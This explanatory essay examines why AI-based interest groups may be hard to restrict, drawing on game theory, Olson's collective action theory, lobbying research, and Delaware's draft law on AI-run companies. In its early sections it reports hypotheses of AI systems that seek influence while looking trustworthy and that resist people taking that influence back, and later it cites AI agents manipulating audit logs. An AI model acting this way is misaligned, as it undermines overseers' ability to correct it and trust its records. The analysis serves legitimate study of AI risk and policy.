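# Why it may be hard to limit AI-based interest groups once AI systems are widely deployed

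## What are AI-based interest groups, and what would it mean to restrict them?

An AI-based interest group is a set of actors whose wealth or influence depends on the wide use of AI systems, and who act to protect that use. Farmers, doctors and oil companies have long lobbied, donated, sued and campaigned to defend their stakes in particular policies, and AI has given a growing number of people and firms a similar stake. Several years before chatbots came into general use, writers on AI safety were asking, in one form or another, whether anyone could still restrain such groups once AI systems had spread through the economy.

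Existing interests, meaning those who held economic or political power before AI was widely deployed, might want to restrict AI-based interest groups. They include workers and their unions, professions such as law and medicine, firms in other industries, political parties, and governments. These groups may disagree with one another or have mixed interests themselves. A hospital may save money with software that its doctors oppose, and a government that fears the influence of AI companies may also want their taxes and their help with weapons. Workers may have a pension fund that owns shares in the firms threatening their jobs.

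A restriction is any binding limit on the size, resources, legal powers, uses or political activity of AI systems or of the groups that depend on them. This excludes non-binding measures, such as a safety pledge that a company can withdraw.

### Three kinds of group

The most familiar kind of AI-based interest group consists of people and firms that depend on AI. It includes developers, chip makers, data centre owners, and investors in any of these. It also includes businesses that have rebuilt their work around AI, and users who have grown attached to a particular product and would resent a law that took it away. All of these groups exist in late 2026, and people run all of them. The politics can work as it does in other industries even if the AI systems have no goals.

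Organisations run mainly by AI systems on behalf of human owners are newer and still experimental. One example is a shop in San Francisco, described in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The startup Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a company credit card to Luna, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision), to run the shop and manage its two human employees. Luna interviewed applicants, found painters online, instructed them by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg report. The shop had lost about $13,000 by then. Andon Labs remained the workers' legal employer, and its human staff settled personnel matters. *An AI store manager just fired its first human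 worker* (Stan, August 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of rules it had written itself. A shop like this has staff, suppliers and a landlord who would lose something if the law closed it, so it could form the basis of an interest group, though a tiny one with human owners in charge.

AI systems that hold resources and pursue their own goals are still hypothetical. Individual agents sometimes act against their instructions, but keeping money or property for years and using it for ends that no owner chose would go much further. The closest legal proposal is in Argentina, where President Javier Milei announced a plan in 2026 for companies that AI would own and operate. Mint's *Javier Milei's proposal of an AI-run company with no humans involved* reports that these companies could have no human shareholders. The draft seems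 more modest. After reading the clause, Lopušek noted in *Sme pripravení na nové virtuálne entity v našich životoch?* that an automated company would still need a human administrator and that directors would remain liable.

Evidence about one kind of group often doesn't apply to another. AI companies winning elections would be weak evidence that AI systems will ever act for themselves. An argument about misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend) does not show that a chip maker's lobbyists are unusually hard to beat.

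### Where the question comes from

Writers on AI safety first raised the question about AI systems and later about companies. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019), who researches AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), described a gradual failure in which AI systems gain influence inside companies, police forces and ministries because they are good at their jobs. He thought this was more likely than the stereotypical AI catastrophe, in which one hostile machine suddenly seizes power.

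Christiano argues that training could select for systems that seek influence, because it tries out a vast number of ways for a system to behave and keeps those that score well. If some of the systems it tried sought influence, they would score well too, since good performance is a way to get more influence. A test for trustworthy behaviour might mostly reward the systems best at looking trustworthy. Early on, such a system would earn money for its owners and give sensible advice, and people would hand more work over to it. Eventually, in Christiano's words, "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems go wrong together, perhaps during a war or a cyberattack. From then on, the systems would have no further reason to cooperate.

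Much of this story is political. Christiano expected people to grow richer for a while, so honest observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. States that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In an open conflict, many humans would probably sympathise with the AI systems. Later writers call the slow version of this loss of influence gradual disempowerment. Christiano was describing what would happen if things went badly, and he wrote that he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. In the discussion under the essay, he said his median expectation was that people would solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

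*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives five reasons why people might not take the influence back. First, institutions that give up AI lose ground to those that keep it. Second, influential people who profit from AI oppose limits. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019 as regulators sought new rules for the company. Third, there is reasonable doubt about whether the changes are bad. Fourth, society comes to depend on the systems and loses the skills to replace them. Fifth, the AI systems may themselves resist. Only the last reason requires AI systems that act on their own account. The other four could operate with human beneficiaries alone, as in ordinary interest-group politics. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that he put most weight on dependence and on resistance by AI systems.

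Less than two weeks after Clarke's post, Richard Ngo (2020) considered in *AGI safety from first principles* whether people would keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. He named four factors that would affect the answer if such systems were not fully aligned: how fast AI develops, how well people can see what a system is planning, how tightly they constrain its deployment, and how well they coordinate politically and economically. He was pessimistic about coordination. Countries had not coordinated enough to prevent global warming, even though it is well documented and worsens gradually, and the path from today's AI to a future danger is much harder to model. He added that the more governments, companies and nonprofits are involved, the harder it is for them to coordinate.

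### What a restriction could limit

A law or treaty could act on five things:

- Compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. A rule could cap the amount of computation that goes into one system, or the share of chips that one owner controls.
- Capability, either directly, with a ceiling on what a system can do, or through the conditions of its use. Ngo's example of the latter is an advanced system confined to secure hardware and a set of approved actions. He thought this safer, and also less likely in a competitive market.
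- Ownership, including mergers. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai imagined some countries barring AI-managed companies from merging while others allowed it to gain an advantage.
- Legal powers, above all legal personhood, the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name. A legislature can grant these piecemeal: Delaware's draft law on AI-run companies would let them own assets and file lawsuits but not go into banking, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*.
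- Political activity, such as donations, lobbying and mass-produced messages to voters.

A limit that restricts one kind of group may not affect another. A chip maker already has legal personhood as a corporation, so it loses little if the law denies personhood to AI systems. A cap on campaign spending would constrain AI companies and their investors, but not an AI system that gains influence by giving good advice. A cap on compute, by contrast, would affect every kind of group because they all depend on it, so they would probably unite to oppose it.

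### Three ways coordination fails

A coordination problem, in the broad sense, is a situation in which all parties would do better by acting together, but each has a reason not to act or cannot trust the others to act. For example, two governments, A and B, might each have to decide whether to restrict AI-based groups at home or allow them to grow. Each cell of the table shows A's payoff first and B's second, using invented numbers where higher is better.

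| | B restricts | B allows |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A allows** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restricts, A gets 3 by restricting and 4 by allowing. If B allows, A gets 0 by restricting and 1 by allowing. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by allowing. B reasons in the same way, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each if both had restricted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by ranking a player's payoffs from best to worst as defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. Trust does not help, because A would do better by allowing even if it were certain that B would restrict.

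Clarke gives a historical example of this pattern. Māori tribes in nineteenth-century New Zealand sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, so each tribe had good reason to trade, but the land sales gave the British a base from which settlers came to dominate the country. Clarke treats such precedents as suggestive but far from decisive.

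With many parties, the same temptation takes the form of free riding, which means enjoying a collective good while leaving others to provide it. (A collective good benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped provide it.) Some collective goods require contributions, such as money for a campaign to limit AI. Others require restraint, as when each country holds back its own AI industry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's argument that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Many parties are already involved in AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, lists laboratories, technology companies, universities, nations and open-source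 communities among the independent actors, and describes their number as growing.

Suppose the payoff for allowing alone falls from 4 to 2 and the rest of the table stays the same. If B restricts, A now prefers to restrict too, because that yields 3 rather than 2. If B allows, A still prefers to allow, which yields 1 rather than 0. This is an assurance game, also called the stag hunt, after a fable in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. There are now two stable outcomes, one where both restrict and one where both allow. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

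Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrict. A's expected payoff is 3p from restricting and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from allowing, so restricting is the better choice only if p is above one half. Two governments that sincerely want limits may therefore both hold off because each suspects the other. The problem gets much worse with more parties. Suppose ten parties face the same payoffs and a single holdout spoils the result. Restricting is then the better choice for a party only if it thinks there is a more than even chance that all nine others will restrict. If the nine decide independently, that takes about 93% confidence in each of them. An assurance game is still easier to escape than a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because reliable information about the other side can be enough, whereas the prisoner's dilemma needs penalties or rewards that change the payoffs.

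Parties that all want an agreement and would keep it can also fail to reach one because they dispute the terms. A country with few data centres might want a cap on compute, while a country with many might prefer to limit what AI systems may do. Suppose the cap is worth 3 to the first country and 2 to the second, the limit on uses is worth the reverse, and no agreement is worth 1 to each. Both countries do better under either rule than under none, but each has reason to hold out for the rule it prefers. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes. According to the encyclopedia's entry on free riding, the same problem appears in Thomas Hobbes's theory of the state, where everyone is better off under some ruler than under none, but people may fight over which ruler and end up without a state.

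*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as either a coordination game or the battle of the sexes. These labels are plausible, but they aren't based on measurements of what governments and companies actually want.

The whole table also depends on the assumption that each side is better off if both restrict (3) than if both allow (1). *The Tragedy of Productivity* rests on the premise that AI at or beyond human level, if developed without adequate safety measures, endangers everyone's existence. Someone who expects AI mainly to cure diseases and raise incomes might swap the two numbers. Two governments that let AI-based groups grow would then have no coordination problem, because that outcome would suit them both.

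### Would people in power let it happen?

The table treats the payoffs as fixed, but they may change. After making the case for worry, Ngo gave a reason to doubt it, which was that taking over the world is very hard and people in power will generally act when they see their positions eroding. He added that problems become easier to reason about once they are concrete, so people may later find solutions that nobody can foresee. If a government comes to see its own AI-based groups as rivals for authority, its payoff from being the only one to allow them falls below 4. If that payoff falls below 3 for both governments, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, and a scare that both witness might lead them to restrict these groups.

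This argument is strong when applied to AI companies, because politicians notice when a company spends money to unseat them. It is weaker for the scenario in *What failure looks like*, where AI systems gain influence by being useful and the people in power may be among those getting richer. Christiano also thought that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never experience the medium-sized one that would have prompted them to act. Ngo expected consensus to come much more easily if AI overtook people over decades rather than within weeks or months, particularly if weaker systems had already misbehaved in alarming ways.

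Ngo has since described one way that people in power can lose the means to act. In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), he argues that pursuing efficiency makes groups reliant on others and less able to resist hostile pressure. One of his examples is the United States, which moved so much manufacturing abroad that most of its military supply chains now depend on Chinese production. Each step saved money, and the loss of autonomy was hard to express in economic terms.

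A reader who commented on Ngo's 2020 essay raised a more basic doubt about whether humans would form a single side at all. The reader argued that people in conflict with other people would recruit AI systems as allies, remove constraints on them and give them more resources, for fear that their rivals would do so first. They might even be right to think that the AI's aims were closer to their own than their human rivals' aims were.

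## Why might the groups that stand to lose fail to act together?

People who all want the same limit on AI may still fail to get it, because each is tempted to free ride on the others' efforts. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard account of this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that self-interested people in a large group usually won't organise to pursue a shared interest, contrary to a common assumption at the time.

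### Olson's argument

Suppose a law would be worth V in total to a group, one member's share of that benefit is the fraction F, and the campaign for the law costs C. A member who paid for the whole campaign would gain FV, so she pays only if FV is greater than C. The group as a whole gains whenever V is greater than C, which is a far easier condition to meet. If C is less than V but greater than FV for every member, the campaign would benefit the group, but no member will pay for it alone.

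The members could share the cost of a campaign, but each has a reason not to contribute. A member benefits from a successful campaign whether or not she contributed, and her small contribution is very unlikely to decide whether it succeeds. The problem gets worse as the group grows, because each member's share of the benefit shrinks, organising becomes harder, and it is harder to notice who has not contributed. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake are therefore more likely to organise than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

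Olson allowed for exceptions. If one member's stake is so large that FV exceeds C for that member, it will contribute even if no one else does, and the others can benefit without contributing. Olson called such a group privileged. A large group can also organise if it offers something that only contributors receive, which he called a selective incentive. A union may provide legal help, and a medical association a journal and insurance. People join for those services, and the organisation spends part of their dues on politics. Compulsory membership has the same effect.

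### A worked example

Imagine a restriction that would be worth $10 billion to 100 million households, or $100 each, and would cost six AI firms $6 billion, or $1 billion each. Society would be $4 billion better off with it. A political campaign for or against it costs $50 million, and a side that campaigns unopposed wins.

Each firm has a stake worth 20 times the cost of the campaign, so it would pay the whole bill if it had to. Each would rather have another firm pay, but six firms can agree in a single meeting to split the cost, at about $8.3 million each. The campaign would cost 500,000 times what a household has at stake.

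If the households split the cost of their campaign equally, each would pay only 50 cents for a benefit of $100. But if the chance of success rises in proportion to the money raised, one household's 50 cents raises that chance by one in 100 million, which is worth a ten-thousandth of a cent to that household. A household that cares only about its own budget therefore keeps the 50 cents. As a result, only the firms campaign, and the restriction fails even though its benefits exceed its costs.

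Olson's exceptions can reverse this result. A newspaper chain that expects to lose $200 million to AI would fund the households' campaign by itself. A union whose two million members join for its legal insurance could also fund it by setting aside $25 of each member's dues. The households' prospects depend heavily on whether some organised body happens to share their goal.

The example also leaves out elections. Voting takes little effort, and a politician who could win office by championing the households has a strong personal reason to do so. But Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, point out that officials who know, as Olson argued, how rarely large groups organise may feel free to ignore much of the population.

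### Do powerful incumbents escape the problem?

Many existing interests, such as doctors, lawyers, broadcasters and unions, organised long ago, unlike scattered households. Olson later argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that stable societies accumulate such groups and that they slow the adoption of new technology, according to a summary on the blog Isegoria. On this view, AI firms face opponents who are already organised.

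A ruler who can forbid a technology outright has an even simpler task, with nobody to organise. Some nineteenth-century monarchies resisted railways and factories that would have raised their own tax revenue. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that they did so because new technology can enrich rivals and create unrest in unfamiliar places, which makes a ruler easier to replace. They call this the political replacement effect.

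In their model, adopting a technology multiplies output by α, which is greater than 1. The ruler taxes that output for as long as he stays in power. His advantage over a challenger is μ if he adopts the technology and γμ if he blocks it, where γ is at least 1 because change erodes the advantage. His chance of staying in power is ½ + μ if he adopts and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks, where α − 1 reflects the gains citizens could get by replacing him. (Neither chance can go below 0 or above 1.) He adopts if α times his chance of staying in power when he adopts is at least as large as his chance when he blocks.

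The table applies this rule to three rulers, with illustrative values of 1.1 for α and 2 for γ. The last two columns show what each ruler can expect from each choice.

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of staying if he adopts | Chance of staying if he blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.05) | 55% | 50% | 0.605 | 0.50 |
| Middling (0.2) | 70% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
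| Secure (0.5) | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The weak ruler adopts because citizens would probably throw him out if he didn't, and the secure ruler adopts because he has nothing to fear. Only the ruler in between blocks adoption, because it would cut his chance of staying in power by ten percentage points, and 10% more output does not make up for that.

Acemoglu and Robinson use this pattern to explain why industry spread so unevenly. They regard the landed aristocracies of Britain and Germany as secure, and the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary as entrenched but afraid. On an index of industrial output per person where Britain in 1900 is 100, Germany rose from 15 in 1860 to 85 in 1913, while Russia rose only from 8 to 20. Russia began to industrialise seriously after losing the Crimean War, and the unrest that followed culminated in the revolution of 1905, much as its rulers had feared.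 This account interprets the history of a few countries and does not test the explanation. It is hard to tell how secure a tsar felt except by looking at what he blocked, which is the behaviour that his insecurity is supposed to explain.

If the model applies to AI, it gives little reason to expect the leading powers to block the technology now. American politicians face strong electoral competition and China's leadership looks well entrenched, and in the model rulers in either position adopt new technology. Ngo's expectation that people in power will act when they see their positions eroding fits best between these extremes, where leaders have power worth protecting but could lose it. A government might move into that middle position if AI companies began to finance its opponents.

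Acemoglu and Robinson also distinguish losing money from losing power. British landowners supported industrialisation even though it reduced land values, because they kept their political position. A group that expects to keep its power can use it to claim part of the gains, so it has less reason to stop the technology.

### Separate settlements

Professions, media companies and unions cannot block AI outright, but they can make it more expensive by suing, striking or withholding their work. They also want different things in return for stopping. A record company may want licence fees, a union may want higher pay and secure jobs, and some campaigners want a ban. An AI firm can often satisfy the record company without slowing its own growth or talking to the others.

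In 2024, for example, the music industry's American trade body sued Udio, a startup whose AI generates songs, on behalf of all three major record companies (Music Business Worldwide, *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*). One of the three, Universal, settled in October 2025. Universal Music Group (2025) announced that the terms included a compensatory payment, licences for recordings and songwriting, and a joint subscription service due in 2026. The service would train its AI on licensed music and let fans customise, stream and share songs, according to Bloomberg's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025), and Universal's artists would receive money from both the settlement and the licences.

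The deal did not cover the other two plaintiffs, Sony and Warner, whose case was apparently set to continue, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025). It also did not end Universal's lawsuit against Suno, a rival of Udio, according to the law firm Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*. Universal now stood to earn more as Udio grew, so by the previous section's definition it had joined an AI-based interest group while still suing another AI company.

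Plaintiffs might hurry to settle because each one that drops out weakens the claims of the rest. Suppose three companies sue together, and each has a 50% chance of winning $300 million, so each claim is worth $150 million on average. If one company drops out, the other two share less evidence and fewer lawyers. Their chance falls to 40%, which makes each claim worth $120 million. If a second drops out, the last company has a 30% chance, and its claim is worth $90 million.

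In this hypothetical example, the AI firm can offer the first company $155 million, the second $125 million and the third $95 million. Each company does better by accepting its offer than by continuing to fight, but together they receive $375 million for a joint claim worth $450 million. A company that expects this has a reason to settle first. However, a real settlement may also help the remaining plaintiffs by showing that an AI firm can afford licences.

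Universal may well have got what it wanted. Others, such as session musicians who own no catalogue to license, hoped to limit AI-generated music for different reasons and lose out because they were relying on a rich company to pay for the fight. In Olson's terms, they belonged to a "privileged group", meaning one with a member that gains enough from the shared goal to pay for it alone, and that member has now left.

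Unions can win limits, though usually narrow ones. In June 2026, members of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA ratified a four-year contract with film studios and streaming services (Fortune, 2026). The studios agreed to use union actors "overwhelmingly", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. If a union production plans to use a synthetic performer (an AI-generated actor that is not a copy of a real one), the union may negotiate over it, and the producers must show that the performer adds "significant additional value".

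This is a full restriction, since the contract binds the studios, and it shows that a large group can act together once it has an organisation. But the contract does not define how much value counts as significant, and illustrators and translators gain nothing from it. The same deal raised minimum pay by 3% a year and increased contributions to the health plan, according to the Miami Herald. A union that bargains over pay and AI together can trade one for the other, which campaigners who want a ban can't do.

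### What studies of lobbying have found

Olson's theory predicts who will take part in a political fight, but not whether the better-funded side will win. The largest study of American lobbying suggests that money helps less than most people think.

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 federal issues, from trade with China to the fees of clinical social workers in nursing homes, for about four years each. To avoid picking famous scandals, they drew a random sample of organisations from lobbyists' mandatory reports, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and identified 2,221 advocates on 214 sides, where a side means everyone who wanted the same outcome. About 40% of the advocates worked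 in government.

The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52% of the 64 issues where a comparison was possible. The side that gave more to election campaigns got its way on 47%. Neither figure differs meaningfully from chance. On 12 issues, those seeking change had far greater resources overall than those resisting it. Policy changed on five of the 12, about the same rate as for all 98 issues.

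The strongest pattern was that policy stayed the same. After four years, it had not changed on six in ten issues. When it did change, the change was more than twice as likely to be large as modest.

Baumgartner and colleagues don't conclude that money is useless. Most sides contained both rich and poor organisations, and since allies win or lose together, the wealth of any one of them predicts little about whether it wins. Rich campaigns also tended to attract rich opponents. Money can also have influence that a table of wins and losses would miss. One lobbyist described an ally in Congress who voted as the lobbyist wanted but would not press colleagues to do the same, because he hoped to raise money from business, especially high-tech companies.

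Citizens' groups, which represent a cause rather than a business or profession, made up about a quarter of the interest groups in the study. That is more than one would expect if nobody ever paid for a collective good. But they spent an average of about $178,000 on lobbying, compared with about $1.05 million for business corporations, and only 25% of them hired outside lobbyists, compared with 78% of corporations. Unions, which can offer what Olson called selective incentives, gave on average more than four times as much to election campaigns as corporations did.

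These results are only partly reassuring for people who want to restrict AI-based groups. The sample contains only issues on which some organisation was already lobbying, so it would probably miss a harm to 100 million households if no one lobbied about it. If money matters little because rich opponents cancel each other out, it may matter more when only one side is rich. The interviews also ended in 2002, years before the first super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates).

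Gilens and Page reached a more pessimistic conclusion from different data. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with median incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population, and recorded which side each of 43 powerful interest groups and industries had taken.

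With the other factors held constant, a proposal had an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it and a 45% chance if four in five did. The chance was 16% when five interest groups strongly opposed a proposal and none favoured it, and 47% when the groups were strongly in favour. It stayed near 30% whether few or many average citizens wanted the change. Business groups together had nearly twice the effect of mass-membership groups, mainly because there were more business groups.

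Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) raises the puzzle of why interest groups matter so much in Gilens and Page's study while money matters so little in the study by Baumgartner and colleagues. One possible answer is that Gilens and Page measured how far the powerful groups leaned to one side, while Baumgartner and colleagues measured which side had more resources, often in fights where both had plenty. Gilens and Page found that business groups seldom took opposite sides of the same proposal. For AI, a lot may therefore depend on whether banks, hospitals and retailers come to oppose the AI companies or become their customers.

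The finding about average citizens has drawn heavy criticism. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reanalysed the same 1,779 proposals. He mainly criticises an earlier analysis by Gilens that kept only the proposals on which rich and poor disagreed. Proposals that the rich liked more than the poor did were generally more likely to pass, and because of how this group was defined, they also tended to have less support among the poor. When Gilens pooled them with proposals that the poor liked more, the effect of the poor's own support seemed to vanish. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

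Gilens and Page used a different method, a single statistical model that includes all the groups. Enns argues that this method can't settle the matter either. The preferences of middle-income and affluent people have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Because the two groups disagree so little, the result depends heavily on how the researchers correct for polling errors.

Enns therefore compared the public as a whole with interest groups. The estimated effect was 3.11 for public opinion and 2.37 for business groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. On this reading, the 100 million households have some power, because politicians may respond to what they want even if they never pay for a campaign.

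Enns makes the stronger argument about average citizens, since data in which two groups nearly always agree can't show that politicians listen to only one of them. But his analysis doesn't refute the claim that business groups have influence, and it doesn't cover the very rich. The affluent in these data are people with a family income of about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. The founders and large investors of AI companies are far richer, and Enns thinks people that wealthy probably have undue influence.

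### An advantage that changes hands

All of this evidence suggests that existing policy has a strong advantage. In Gilens and Page's data, even proposals that 80% of the public supported passed only about 43% of the time. Powerful groups also opposed change more often than they sought it. On proposals where at least one of them took a position, most were against the change in 55% of cases and in favour in 36%. According to a review of *Lobbying and Policy Change* published by the Cato Institute, two of the causes are that policymakers have little attention to spare and that they fear losses more than they value gains.

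Before AI systems enter a field, this advantage can protect the people who want limits. Legislatures do not need a new law to stop AI systems from owning companies, because the law does not yet recognise AI systems as owners. Supporters of the proposals in Delaware and Argentina have to win votes, while opponents only have to cause delay. A doctors' association is in a similar position if the law already reserves prescribing to licensed doctors.

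After deployment, the burden of assembling a majority for change shifts from the companies to their opponents. If a state lets AI systems prescribe medicine, clinics will reorganise around them, and anyone who wants the old rule back will have to assemble that majority. The companies then have the easier job of defending the status quo, and they can warn legislators that patients would lose a service.

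In much of the economy the first stage never happens, because the law usually permits whatever it doesn't forbid. In most places translators have no licensing rule to defend, and nobody needed permission to sell machine translation to their clients. Such workers have to campaign for change from the start, against odds that licensed professions face only after failing to defend their existing rules.

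Even an old industry with existing policy on its side can lose suddenly. Baumgartner and colleagues followed several issues, including the sulphur content of American petrol, which had changed little for years. A report then showed that cutting sulphur would reduce harmful emissions much more than redesigning engines would. Carmakers had a large stake in the outcome, since the alternative was to redesign their engines, and they joined environmentalists in supporting a stricter rule. The oil refiners struggled to answer the science. The government cut the permitted level by 90%, and according to the Cato Institute's review, the cost of new equipment bankrupted many small refineries in the western United States.

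## Why do firms and governments compete to let AI-based groups grow?

Some governments are drafting laws to give AI-run companies legal status, and some firms are handing decisions to AI systems without waiting for such laws. Much of the pressure to do so comes from competition. A firm can lose customers to a cheaper rival that employs fewer people, a state can lose fees and investment to another with looser rules, and a country can fall behind a military rival.

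### Firms

Suppose two companies process insurance claims for $100 each. Both pay people to check an AI system's decisions, which costs $10 per claim and prevents an average of $15 in harm to claimants. If nobody can sue over that harm, a company that dismisses its checkers can cut its price to $95, take customers from its rival and still earn $5 more per claim. The rival then has to do the same. As they compete, the companies pass most of the savings on to customers, so they may end up with roughly the profits they started with, but without staff who could take over the decisions again.

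Courts can change this calculation. When judges decide whether a company was careless, they often look at what others in the same trade do. Suppose a company that drops its checkers while its rival keeps them can expect to pay the full $15 in damages. If both drop them, each pays only $2, because checking no longer looks like ordinary care. Each company now does better to match its rival's choice, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Limited liability can undo this. If the owners can lose no more than $6 of the $15, each company again does better to drop its checkers, whatever its rival does.

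There is little evidence yet of how strong this pressure is. Spotlight Delaware reported that Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee that studied AI-run companies, told a meeting in June 2026 that the bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. Such access is much less than control of a bank. The shop that the AI agent Luna runs in San Francisco was losing money. A firm without human managers may also lose business, since clients and suppliers often want a person to be accountable for mistakes.

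### What Delaware has drafted

Delaware is the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). A draft bill dated 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), would create a new type of business called an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage on behalf of a human or corporate owner.

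An AIC could sue and be sued in its own name and do whatever was necessary or convenient for its stated purpose, which would include making contracts and holding property. It could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. When a reporter asked the bill's main drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" but did not believe any company would try it.

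Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member. The member could be a person or an ordinary Delaware company, but only organisations could join the trial, so a person would have to set up a company first. The member could retrain the agent, withdraw surplus money or dissolve the AIC at any time, and an AIC without a member would have to close. On paper, this offers little to an AI system that wants to keep resources for its own goals, but an inattentive member might never use those powers. The draft also forbids an AIC from owning another AIC, but does not expressly stop it from owning an ordinary company that owns one.

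The main attraction for the member is limited liability. The member would not owe the AIC's debts merely because it owned the AIC. It also would not be liable for the AIC's acts under the usual rules about agents, provided the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. This means that the AIC's assets must exceed its debts by a minimum sum, which Delaware's Secretary of State would set, and that it must hold at least that sum in cash or similar assets. The member would lose its protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or if it let the AIC do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

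Suppose an AIC with $1.5 million in assets causes $10 million of damage. Under ordinary limited liability, the victims could recover only the $1.5 million. But the draft also obliges the member to add money whenever the AIC falls below its required capital, and it lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, that duty would make the member pay the rest of the $10 million, which would defeat the purpose of limited liability. A court would have to decide which rule prevails.

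The trial would last 30 months, each test could last at most 24 months, and the law would lapse 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice would choose the participants. It could also exempt them from particular state laws and licences if the agency concerned consented. An AIC in the trial could deal only with other organisations, not individual consumers. Before doing so, it would have to disclose which organisation was behind it, when the test would end, that its owner had limited liability and that Delaware did not endorse it.

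The AI agent would have to record every action it took, and the owner would have to give officials the records on request. The agent would write these records itself, and they would help only if they were accurate. The law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) points to recent incidents in which AI agents manipulated records and audit logs. The public would have even less information than officials, because the draft exempts the records that participants submit from Delaware's freedom of information law.

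### Why would a state offer this?

Delaware gets about a third of its revenue, more than $2 billion a year, from taxes and fees on companies that could easily move their legal home elsewhere. Texas and Nevada have competed for these companies for the last four years, partly by making their laws friendlier to managers. Fasken notes that several prominent companies have left Delaware for those states. Delaware Public Media's *Money and Politics in Delaware* (2026) reports a November forecast of no growth in revenue from these taxes and fees.

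Delaware officials have been open about wanting more revenue. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* recounts that in April the billionaire investor Mark Cuban urged any governor who wanted more revenue to let people form companies with an AI agent, because "First to market makes a killing". Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!" and linked to the state's plans, which were already under way. In June, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues".

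The direct gains would be small at first. Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so 20,000 of them would bring in $20 million, or 1% of what Delaware already collects. The state would lose as much if companies that provide 1% of its revenue moved to Texas. Its reputation for offering the newest legal forms may therefore matter more to Delaware than the new tax revenue.

Supporters also fear competition from abroad. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that a ban is unlikely to work and that AI-run businesses will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if they cannot register in the United States. Argentina's plan for AI companies makes such competition plausible. But a company registered abroad still needs customers, payment services and computing power, and a government can regulate those at home wherever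 the company is registered.

John Nay, who wrote that article with the Secretary of State, is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, a company that builds law and regulation into AI systems. The article announced that Norm Ai would lead a partnership with the state to develop the framework for AICs. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* reports that Delaware paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September. Nay is not on the committee that developed the draft, but its chair, Callahan, started an AI consulting business in 2025 with another member.

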